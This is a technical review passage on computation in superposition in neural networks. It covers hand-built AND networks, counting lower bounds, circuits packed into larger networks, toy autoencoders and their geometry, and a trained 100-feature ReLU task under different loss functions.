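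## Hand-built networks that compute on shared neurons

A layer that only stores features can rely on a decoder to recover them. Most layers also compute new features from old ones, such as "mentions a dog, in French" from "mentions a dog" and "is written in French". A layer computes in superposition if it computes more of these nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Several researchers have shown that this is possible by building networks with hand-chosen weights, and have calculated how much more width computing features takes than storing them.

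### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

When a layer only stores features, the inactive features add nothing to the activations, so the typical readout error of about $\sqrt{k/N}$ doesn't depend on the number of inactive features.

Inactive features also add error to a computation, because the weights that read them act on every input. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads 1,000 inactive features. It should receive zero, but it receives the sum of 1,000 small reading errors. If the errors have a typical size of 0.03 and random signs, their sum is typically about 0.95, nearly as large as an active feature with value 1. The ReLU passes any positive error on to the following layer along with the signal.

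### The AND of every pair

The standard test problem is to compute the AND of every pair of F on-off features, at most k of which are active. A single neuron can compute one AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i + f_j - 1)$. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, need far fewer neurons because they only require that a linear readout recover each AND with an error below ε. They connect each feature to each neuron with probability $p = \log^2 F/\sqrt{N}$, using weights of 1 and a bias of −1. If $S_i$ is the set of neurons connected to feature i, neuron t computes

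$$a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i:\, t \in S_i} f_i - 1\Big),$$

so it fires when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of features i and j, take the average of $a_t$ over the neurons connected to both.

The average reading depends on which of the two features are active:

- If both are active, the reading is $1 + (k-2)p$. Each neuron in the average has the correct output of 1, plus 1 for every other active feature connected to it.
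- If only one is active, it cancels the bias, and the other active features produce a false reading of $(k-1)p$.
- If neither is active, a neuron fires only when it is connected to two other active features. The false reading is about $k^2p^2/2$.

All three errors shrink as N grows, because p shrinks. Each pair also needs enough shared neurons to make its average reliable, and in this construction each pair shares about $Np^2 = \log^4 F$ neurons.

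For example, with 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons, p = 0.05 and three active features, each pair of features shares about 25 neurons. The readout for an AND that should be 1 is about 1.05, while the readout for a pair with only one active feature is about 0.10, give or take 0.06. A threshold of one half separates the two cases for nearly all pairs, so 10,000 neurons can replace the 499,500 needed if each pair had its own neuron.

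These networks compute on the neurons that features share, so every pair of features must share some, unlike in a storage code. Two random codewords of w neurons share $w^2/N$ on average, so w must be at least about $\sqrt{N}$. An exact design, in which all pairs share the same number of neurons, cannot code more features than neurons, because the F-by-F matrix of shared-neuron counts would have full rank, which requires N to be at least F.

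The proven width is of order $\log^8 F/\varepsilon^2$, which eventually grows more slowly than any power of F. At realistic sizes, though, the logarithmic factor is very large. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 F$ is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = ¼ and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives 400 billion neurons, not many fewer than the 500 billion pairs of features. The smaller example shows that this guarantee is very conservative.

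Hänni and colleagues also prove that random Gaussian weights without biases can do the same job. The readout for features i and j adds up the neurons where their weights have the same sign and subtracts those where the signs differ. If the weights have variance 1 and only feature i is active, both groups have an average output of 0.40, so they cancel. If only i and j are active, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33, and the positive difference indicates the AND.

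### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far the layer has received each feature separately. In a deep network the features arrive in superposition, and each reading has an error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A neuron in the sparse construction reads pF features, or about $F/\sqrt{N}$ without the logarithms. If the errors have random signs, their sum is typically

$$\sqrt{\frac{F}{\sqrt{N}}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{F}}{N^{3/4}} .$$

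The noise is small when the number of neurons N is well above $F^{2/3}$, where F is the number of features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million features need about 10,000 neurons. One theorem in the paper gives a smaller width of about $\sqrt{F}$, but its proof only outlines how the errors combine. The paper's detailed noise estimate gives $F^{2/3}$, as does its abstract.

### Error-correction layers

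The outputs of an AND layer are only approximately 0 or 1. If another AND layer uses them directly, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each AND layer with a layer that restores the values.

This error-correction layer reads every feature and writes it onto a new random set of about $\sqrt{N/k}$ neurons, with random signs. Without errors, each neuron would then receive a whole number, usually −1, 0 or 1. A few ReLUs can round the actual sum to the nearest whole number. For instance,

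$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)$$

is 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3. Shifted copies of this function add up to a staircase with flat steps around −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Any error below 1/3 disappears completely, and the remaining interference comes only from the overlaps in the new code.

Rounding works only if the noise at each neuron stays below 1/3. The noise again follows the estimate $\sqrt{F}/N^{3/4}$, so the number of features can grow roughly as $N^{1.5}$. Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers to imitate a logic circuit that has L steps and F values at each step. Their network has width about $F^{2/3}k^2$ and depth 2L. The result holds for all but a negligible share of the inputs that produce at most k active values at every step. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting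 material.

The practical capacity can lie far below $N^{1.5}$. Suppose a layer has a million neurons and five million features, four of them active. Each feature uses 500 neurons, and each neuron is shared by 2,500 features. The reading errors are about 0.002 each and add up to noise of about 0.1 at a neuron, so fewer than one neuron in 1,000 rounds to the wrong number. With a billion features, which is $N^{1.5}$, the noise would be about 1.4 and rounding would fail.

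### A lower bound from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that no construction can compute many more than $N^2$ features, at least for a network that must be able to compute many different functions.

Suppose one architecture can compute any of $M$ functions, depending on its parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can identify the function by running the network on every input. Describing the parameters therefore takes at least about $\log_2 M$ bits for nearly all of the functions.

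To get a large M, Adler and Shavit fix F′ pairs of features and let their ANDs appear in any order at the output. This gives F′! functions, and $\log_2(F'!)$ is of order $F' \log F'$. The bound still holds if the network is wrong on any fixed fraction less than one half of the test inputs. The proof then uses only orderings that differ in enough places that the errors cannot turn one into another, as in an error-correcting code.

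If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the network needs order $F' \log F'$ parameters. A fixed number of N-by-N weight matrices has order $N^2$ parameters, and hence

$$N \;\geq\; c\,\sqrt{F' \log F'}$$

for some constant c. For a million outputs, $\log_2(F'!)$ is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, a single square weight matrix would need at least 1,520 neurons. Merely storing a million features for a fixed number of active ones takes a width of order log F′, so the gap between storing and computing is exponential.

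The pairwise-AND layer of Hänni and colleagues doesn't violate this bound, even though it computes F′ = F(F − 1)/2 outputs with only about $F^{2/3}$ neurons, or about $F'^{1/3}$. The AND of every pair is a single fixed function, so the parameters don't have to distinguish it from any others. Adler and Shavit's bound also weakens if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, because the parameters then only have to specify which F′ pairs the network uses, and there is nothing to specify if it uses all of them.

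### A construction close to the bound

Adler and Shavit also build a network with order $\sqrt{F'}\log F'$ neurons that computes any chosen list of F′ ANDs without error when at most two inputs are active. This neuron count is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log F'}$ of their lower bound. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and each feature uses about log F′ neurons.

In the simplest case, where each input belongs to only one AND, the network computes

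$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C_1 D_1\, \mathrm{ReLU}(C_0 D_0\, x - 1)\big).$$

The matrix $D_0$ reads each input feature by averaging over its codeword. $C_0$ then writes both features in a pair onto the same random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call the output channel. With the bias of −1, these neurons fire only if both inputs are active. $D_1$ averages over each channel, $C_1$ writes the result onto a fresh codeword, and further ReLU steps remove the small errors. The four matrices each have a row or column for every feature, but the finished network uses only the products $C_0D_0$ and $C_1D_1$, which are just N-by-N.

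An input that belongs to several ANDs has to write to several channels. If it belongs to $F'^{1/4}$ ANDs, it uses about $F'^{1/4}\log F'$ neurons. Two such inputs share about $\log F'$ neurons by chance, which the averaging can still handle. If inputs belong to more ANDs than this, the overlaps become too large. Adler and Shavit therefore give each of these heavily used inputs one reusable codeword, as Hänni and colleagues do for all inputs. There are fewer than about $2F'^{3/4}$ heavily used inputs, so the longer codewords still fit. An AND of one heavily used input and one less used input needs a separate method, with an extra gate that detects when two heavily used inputs are active.

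Because the outputs are exact, one such network can feed another without errors building up. The random choices occasionally fail, but the designer can test every pair of inputs in advance and make new choices if any pair gives a wrong answer. The main weakness is the limit on active features. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by order $k2^k\log F$. For k = 20 this factor is above 20 million, whereas the width in Hänni and colleagues' circuit theorem grows only as $k^2$.

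### Why one construction reaches N^1.5 and the other nearly N²

Both constructions have about the same total interference. When one feature is active, the squared readings of all the inactive features add up to about F/N, close to the average that the rank-trace bound requires. Hänni and colleagues' estimate spreads this total over all F features, with an error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ each. In Adler and Shavit's network, only about $F\log^2 F/N$ features have any error, of size 1/log F, and the readings of the others are exactly zero.

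The difference in capacity comes from the length of the codewords onto which the layer writes these readings. With w neurons per feature, each neuron serves Fw/N features, and if the errors have random signs the typical noise at a neuron is

$$\sqrt{\frac{Fw}{N}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{Fw}}{N} .$$

This limits F to about $N^{1.5}$ when w is near $\sqrt{N}$, and to about $N^2/\log F$ when w is near $\log F$. The limit for Adler and Shavit's construction is lower by another logarithmic factor because its errors are all positive and cannot cancel.

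One shared neuron causes an error of 1/w, so short codewords lead to larger errors. Long codewords keep each error near $1/\sqrt{N}$, so Hänni and colleagues can allow more active features. Long codewords also let every pair of features share neurons. Adler and Shavit avoid the need for shared neurons by choosing a channel for each AND that the network has to compute. Hänni and colleagues expect the real limit to be around $N^2$, but they don't prove this.

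### Packing small circuits into a large network

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended this approach from single logic gates to small networks in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They concluded that the number of small networks, or circuits, that fit into a large one depends on the circuits' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. But a commenter on the post reported that the noise grew too fast from layer to layer, and according to a correction from August 2025, some of the math was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, by Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq, gives a construction that avoids the noise problem.

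Linsefors and Bushnaq pack T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into a network with N neurons per layer. They divide each layer of the network into d groups of N/d neurons and assign the first neuron of every circuit to the first group, the second to the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which often fire together, therefore never share a network neuron. Within each group, every circuit gets w neurons that carry copies of the same value, and any two circuits may share at most one of these neurons. To stay within this limit, they space the copies evenly and choose the spacings by their prime factors. They also reshuffle the assignments at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

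Each group is therefore a packing on N/d neurons, and the limit on the number of codewords in a packing gives

$$T\,w(w-1) \;\leq\; \frac{N}{d}\left(\frac{N}{d} - 1\right).$$

If k circuits are active and an inactive circuit shares a neuron with each of them, the inactive circuit's error is about k/w, so w must be larger than k. The packing bound then limits T to about $N^2/(k^2d^2)$. The full error calculation gives the same limit up to logarithmic factors.

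In the first layer the designer can place the inputs directly on the neurons that will use them, so inactive circuits receive errors only from active ones, of size about $\sqrt{kd/N}$. The construction assumes that a small error cannot switch on an inactive circuit, for example because its neurons have negative biases. Neurons used only by inactive circuits then stay at zero, on the flat part of the ReLU. But neurons that belong to an active circuit have to let signals through, and they also let in noise from the inactive circuits that share them. This noise appears from the second layer onward, and by layer l it has grown to about

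$$\sqrt{\frac{(l-1)\,k\,T d^2}{N^2}} .$$

Without the flat part of the ReLU, each layer would multiply the error by about $\sqrt{Td/N}$, which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons than the network. A single-layer test would therefore miss the main source of error.

Linsefors and Bushnaq infer that each circuit must use only a small share of the neurons, since any connection that carries signal also carries noise. They don't predict that few neurons fire on each input. Two active ReLUs can also form a flat region, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant for x above 1.

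*Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework with hand-written weights that rotate two-dimensional inputs. A commenter on the post reported that the framework works when $T(d/N)^2$ is below 0.004. The circuits can then have more neurons in total than the network only if N is at least 250 times d, and ten times as many only if N is at least 2,500 times d. The commenter noted that this condition leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

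### A construction without errors

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) removes the noise entirely when only one circuit is active. The network's N neurons form N/d blocks, and each circuit corresponds to an ordered pair of blocks (i, j). The input starts in block i, together with codes for i and j. In the next layer, a large negative bias silences every block except j, and the weights from block i to block j are those of the circuit's first layer. The result then passes back from j to i through the second layer's weights and continues to alternate between the two blocks.

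Since every ordered pair of blocks has its own weights, the network holds exactly $N^2/d^2$ circuits. It needs L + 2 layers for circuits of depth L, plus some extra neurons for the codes. Gibson tested only one layer of a similar version, with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 on 1,024 neurons and 256 more neurons for the codes. Because the output has the same format as the input, further layers would work the same way.

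Gibson prefers exact solutions because later layers can greatly amplify a small error, which makes the constants in asymptotic formulas large and hard to calculate. One commenter pointed out that the problem lets the designer hide a description of the active circuit's weights in the input code and have a general-purpose network run the circuit from that description. The number of circuits would then be a poor measure of what the network has to store. Gibson agreed that this was a good argument against the setup.

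### What an existence proof shows

Building weights by hand doesn't show that gradient descent would find them, but the lower bound also applies to trained networks if the architecture has to be able to learn every function in the family. The result for random weights makes evidence from trained networks harder to interpret. If a linear readout can recover an AND from a layer's activations, that AND may have been recoverable before training, and later layers may not use it.

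A small example in *Computation in Superposition* shows how a trained network can differ from a hand-built one. The task is to recognize eight famous athletes from their first and last names. The hand-built network has six neurons, and each athlete's two names together switch on three of them. "Peyton Ruth", which mixes the names of two athletes, switches on only two neurons, so a threshold of 2.5 rejects it.

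A trained network of the same size used this method in only some of its neurons. The others gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. The scores of a correct pair cancel, while any other pair leaves a remainder that makes one of two neurons fire. Two neurons can recognize any number of people this way, as long as no name occurs twice. But their output doesn't identify the person, so a later layer that used the person's identity would still need something like the hand-built code.

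Networks trained on AND tasks can also resemble the hand-built constructions or differ from them. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found output channels in small trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025), however, describes dense circuits, whereas most of the theory assumes sparse weights.

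## What small autoencoders learn

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on features they had invented to find out which codes training itself produces. Much of the later work on superposition builds on this experiment.

### The toy autoencoder

Each input is a list of F feature values. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The network compresses the list into N numbers, h = Wf, and then tries to rebuild it:

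$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

A network that reconstructs its own input in this way is an autoencoder. Training adjusts W and the bias b to reduce the average of $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ determines how much errors on feature i count.

In one demonstration, five features of decreasing importance share two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At p = 0.2 it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at p = 0.1 all five form a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the N most important features, however sparse they are.

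The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why these changes are abrupt. Let the features have importance 1 and I, with I at most 1. If the network stores only the first and always reports the average value for the second, the expected loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If it stores them as an opposite pair with no bias, errors occur only when both are active. Each readout is then too low by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$. The pair is better when

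$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I},$$

which is 0.57 for equally important features and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important. The two losses cross at this point, and the best weights jump from one solution to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and found similarly sharp boundaries in trained networks when they varied p and the relative importance.

Besides dropping a feature, making it share a dimension or giving it its own, the autoencoder can give two uncorrelated features the same direction. Shi and colleagues report an exact calculation by Tom McGrath showing that this can happen in the version without a bias when both features are dense and important.

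### Feature capacity

The capacity of a feature measures how much of a dimension it has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2} .$$

Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality. For unit-length directions, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 plus the squared overlaps with all other features:

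- In an opposite pair, $C_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2$.
- In a triangle, $C_i = 1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$.
- In a pentagon, two overlaps are 0.31 and two are −0.81. Their squares add up to 3/2, so $C_i = 1/(1 + \tfrac32) = 2/5$.

The capacities never add up to more than N, because each capacity $C_i$ is at most the leverage $\ell_i$, and the leverages add up to N. The bound $C_i \leq \ell_i$ holds because a tied readout, scaled to a gain of 1, has total squared cross-talk $1/C_i - 1$, while the best linear readout has $1/\ell_i - 1$, which cannot be larger.

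The sum reaches N only if the tied readout is the best linear readout for every feature, up to scale. Ivanov et al. and Scherlis et al. prove that the code must then split into mutually orthogonal blocks, each of which is a tight frame, so features in different blocks don't interfere with each other.

Trained autoencoders come close to this limit. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and the capacities added up to approximately N throughout. Random unit directions have a total capacity of about FN/(F + N). This is only 341 with 512 dimensions, so training clearly does better than chance there, but it is already 15.8 with 16 dimensions, so we can learn little about training from a total near 16. A total of N also doesn't guarantee a usable code, since the repeated basis described earlier reaches it too.

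### The shapes and the best possible frames

Elhage and colleagues looked for regular shapes by training networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As they made the features sparser, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of p. The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a particular shape.

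| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity | Largest overlap, ignoring sign | Welch bound | Largest positive overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | None |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

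The last shape is a cube with one face rotated 45 degrees. In their ideal form, all five shapes are tight frames and so have the smallest possible total squared overlap. The first three also reach the Welch bound, and the pentagon comes as close to it as five directions in a plane can.

This agreement holds within each block but not for the whole layer. Sixty features stored as 30 opposite pairs have a coherence of 1, the worst possible value, while the Welch bound for 60 directions in 30 dimensions is 0.13. Opposite pairs still work because the ReLU removes negative interference when a single feature is active, so only positive overlap does harm. At most 2N directions in N dimensions can avoid positive overlap, and N opposite pairs reach that number, which makes them a good solution over a wide range of sparsity. Storing more than 2N features requires shapes such as the pentagon, where a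 small negative bias removes some of the positive interference.

Training doesn't always find the most even arrangement either. Five features in three dimensions could each have a capacity of 3/5, but Elhage and colleagues found a triangle combined with a pair, with capacities of 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair. This is the rock-paper-scissors code from earlier, which is 5 percent above the rank-trace floor.

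The shapes also depend on the features being alike. In a network with five features in two dimensions, making one feature rarer first distorts the pentagon. Once that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changes to two opposite pairs and leaves the rare feature out. Gradient descent does not easily move between such solutions, so Elhage and colleagues trained each of these networks several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. They thought the geometry might be partly specific to their model.

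### A different loss and larger blocks

Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that has to compute something with its features instead of rebuilding them. The target is the single number $\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature i. The network has N neurons that square their inputs, and it adds up their outputs and a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best bias, the expected loss is

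$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 .$$

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. It is large when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first sum measures errors in the strength of each feature, and the second measures interactions between features where the target has none.

When κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution, both kinds of error have the same weight. Minimizing the loss then means finding the best rank-N approximation to a diagonal matrix of importances, which keeps the N largest. Above 3, errors in strength have relatively more weight, so storing more features lowers the loss despite some interference. At 3 or below, each feature gets a full dimension or none, apart from ties at exactly 3.

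Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature's active values are spread evenly around zero, κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. If they are always 1 or −1, κ = 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3. Whether a feature shares dimensions also depends on its importance. With six features on three neurons, evenly spread values and p = 0.1, a feature shares dimensions if its importance is between 0.18 and 2.1 times that of the others. The network does not represent a feature below this range, and it gives a feature above the range a dimension of its own.

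The features that share dimensions in this model form one large block instead of many pairs and triangles. In a large block, the network can divide capacity among features in any proportions, but each feature's capacity then determines the length of its direction vector, up to a common scale. The quadratic loss favors this relation between capacity and length. Small blocks allow more freedom in the lengths, which seems to help the ReLU autoencoder. They are also easier to interpret, because a suitable rotation leaves each neuron with only a few features. In a large block, every neuron responds to many features under any rotation.

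### Compressed sensing as an upper limit

Elhage and colleagues list several differences between their autoencoder and compressed sensing. Their decoder is a single linear map and a ReLU, not a general optimization procedure. Each feature is active with some probability, whereas compressed sensing assumes a fixed maximum number of active features. The network also learns its measurement matrix, and it can sacrifice unimportant features to recover others more accurately.

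Because their decoder is much weaker, they treat the limits of compressed sensing as an upper limit on superposition. Recovery needs N of order k log(F/k), which seems to allow exponentially many features. But if every feature is active with probability p, then k is about pF and grows with the number of features. The condition becomes

$$N \;\geq\; c\,pF\log\frac1p$$

for some constant c, so F can grow only in proportion to N. Leaving out the constant and using natural logarithms, the limit is about 4 features per dimension for p = 0.1 and 22 for p = 0.01.

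The trained networks show the same proportional growth, since doubling N doubled the number of features they learned. This growth also shows that the networks lack worst-case guarantees. Doubling N and F at the same p doubles the typical number of active features, but a worst-case guarantee for a single ReLU step would then require nearly four times the width. Training minimizes average error, which rare failures barely affect.

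When both features in an opposite pair are active, the weaker one disappears from the autoencoder's output and the stronger one shrinks. The cover decoder, by contrast, errs only by adding false features.

These autoencoders can't test the prediction that good codewords are sparse and regular. The hidden layer has no ReLU, so its axes are arbitrary, which makes the number of neurons per feature arbitrary too.

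The experiment's setup also includes much of what makes superposition useful. Every feature has its own entry in the input, there are more features than dimensions, and the network is trained to reconstruct each one. Because the features are independent and have equal variance, they share no patterns that the network could use to compress them. Overlap can then only add noise to a readout, which the network can at best limit or filter. Giving the features equal importance and sparsity also favors regular shapes.

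### Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed that neurons can become polysemantic, each representing several features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, random initial weights can push several features toward the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them there.

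If each of F features is assigned at random to one of N neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is F(F − 1)/(2N). With 100 features, this is about 50 pairs on 100 neurons and about 5 on 1,000 neurons. If the signs are also random, on average half of these pairs have opposite signs, so a ReLU can separate their features whenever only one is active.

Lecomte and colleagues used inputs that never contained two such features at once, so this kind of sharing did not increase the loss. If the features sometimes occurred together, separating them would lower the loss, and many of the collisions might disappear. Still, initialization can matter in other small networks too. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that starting with negative biases made neurons respond to fewer features without increasing the loss.

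Coding theory has no counterpart to these collisions, because a designer with enough neurons would give each feature its own. Collisions and rotated directions can both make neurons polysemantic without crowding, so polysemantic neurons are not proof of it.

### Correlated features that help one another

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that tend to occur together. The networks stored these features at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. If only one direction was available for two correlated features, the network stored their sum. Features that never occurred together usually ended up in opposite directions.

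In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on real text and found a larger role for overlap. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words, other than common function words, in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input records which of these words occur in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs, and they trained on about 1.6 million passages.

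Overlap can help when two features always have the same value f. If an autoencoder stores both in one dimension with weight $1/\sqrt2$, each readout is ½f from the feature itself plus ½f from its partner, which gives exactly f. The two directions are identical, so the coherence is as bad as possible, but reconstruction is perfect. If one feature occurred alone, both readouts would be half its value.

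If the feature values vary along at most N independent patterns, a linear autoencoder can rebuild them exactly, with interference supplying the part of each feature that its own direction leaves out. This solution also needs smaller weights, whose squares add up to about N, compared with about F when each feature has a direction of length one and the ReLU filters out interference. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sums are about 200 and 10,000. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, therefore favors overlap between correlated features.

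The trained networks behaved as expected. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The months of the year formed a circle because neighboring months occur together more often than distant ones. "December" increased the readout of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly canceled.

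Helpful overlap and filtering can work together on the same word. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but in 81 percent of the test passages that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance of only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

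The balance also depends on the number of dimensions. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Prieto and colleagues don't have a general rule for when one arrangement replaces another.

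The rank-trace bound still applies to these codes, but low overlap is no longer a measure of quality, because the earlier error calculations assumed uncorrelated features and the worst-case guarantees cover combinations of words that rarely occur in text. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face also arrange them in a circle, even when the numbers are uncorrelated in the data, so a circle doesn't prove that overlap is helpful. Prieto and colleagues attribute this circle to the sine and cosine values the network uses in its calculation, which would produce a circle without any superposition.

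## Networks trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

The autoencoders in the last section were trained only to rebuild their inputs. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a small network trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. It reached a lower loss than 50 neurons seemed to allow, so it looked like an example of computation in superposition that nobody had designed. Later work traced the low loss to a side effect of the setup. In 2026, training with a different loss function produced a network that does share its neurons among all 100 features.

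### The original task

Braun and colleagues built the network to test methods that break a network's weights into simpler parts. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix E places the features along 100 unit-length directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, which serves as a small residual stream. Fifty ReLU neurons without biases read from this space and add their output to it. The network then reads its output for each feature along that feature's direction. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines the target for feature i as $f_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$. The residual connection carries $f_i$ past the neurons, so they should only have to supply the ReLU.

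The naive solution gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the other 50. An active feature is positive half the time, and the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so ignoring a feature gives an average loss of 1/6 when it is active. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and handled all the features about equally well.

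### The mixing term in the residual connection

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the neurons had a different task from the intended one. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 100 orthogonal directions, but random directions are only nearly orthogonal, with typical overlaps of about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers $E^\top E f$ instead of f, and the neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is

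$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Bf, \qquad B = I - E^\top E .$$

The matrix B mixes a little of each active feature into every other output.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network directly on this target and got the same results. Replacing B with a random symmetric matrix gave almost the same loss. Without mixing, the network did no better than the naive solution, and as they increased the mixing from zero, the loss at first fell almost linearly. To test whether mixing merely helps training find a solution that would work without it, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or higher.

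The extra mixing term makes the task easier. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the network uses it, but a rank argument accounts for most of the gain. When one feature is active, the output is a combination of the neurons' 50 output vectors, so all possible outputs lie in a 50-dimensional space. Without mixing, the 100 target vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Any 50-dimensional space then misses half of their total squared length, so no choice of weights can bring the loss below 0.083. With mixing, the targets extend further in some directions than in others, and a network that covers the 50 directions where they extend furthest misses less than half. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the limit to about 0.057, slightly below the loss of the trained network.

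This argument fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' weight directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the mixing matrix's top 50 eigenvectors. They also built a network from a factorization of the mixing matrix alone. That network also beat the naive loss, but it did not do as well as the trained network.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(f). Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so two of the 100 were active on average. When they trained on the squared error, the network still did not share neurons among features. It computed half the features perfectly and ignored the rest.

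They then trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. The network now handled all 100 features about equally well. To measure this, they divided the standard deviation of the features' squared errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. Training on the squared error gave 0.999. Every exponent they tried above 2 (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8) gave a ratio between 0.028 and 0.046. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's. Adding the best constant to the ignored outputs only reduced this to 26 times.

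A short calculation, which is not theirs, suggests why 2 is the dividing line. Suppose one feature is active at value 1 and every feature has the same gain g, so that its own output is g instead of 1. By the rank-trace bound, the squared cross-talk into the other 99 outputs adds up to at least g² on average. The squared error is therefore at least

$$(1-g)^2 + g^2 ,$$

which is smallest at g = ½, where it equals ½. The naive solution also averages ½, because its error is 1 for half the features and 0 for the rest. Sharing neurons thus gains nothing even in the best case. It does worse when several features are active, because they distort one another on the neurons they share.

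For the fourth power, the way the cross-talk is distributed matters. If it is spread evenly over the 99 other outputs, the loss is

$$(1-g)^4 + 99\left(\frac{g^2}{99}\right)^2 = (1-g)^4 + \frac{g^4}{99} .$$

The minimum loss is about 0.0056, at g = 0.82, while the naive solution still averages ½. An evenly spread code also has a lower loss than the naive solution for any exponent q above 2, because even with a gain of only ½ its loss is below $2^{1-q}$, which is less than ½.

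This simple model agrees well with two measurements. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the trained network's outputs followed a ReLU with a slope of 0.81 instead of 1. They explain the lower slope as a response to interference, since weakening the output for the active feature also weakens the false signals in the inactive ones. The model also predicts that a network with a gain of 0.82 has a squared error 42 percent higher than the naive solution. In a separate replication with an activation probability of 0.01, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports a squared error of 0.00119 for training on the fourth power, which is 43 percent higher than the 0.00083 for training on the square.

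The model overestimates how much worse the naive solution does on the fourth-power loss, giving a factor of about 90 instead of 28. It leaves out inputs with several active features and treats cross-talk as perfectly even, which no code of this size can achieve.

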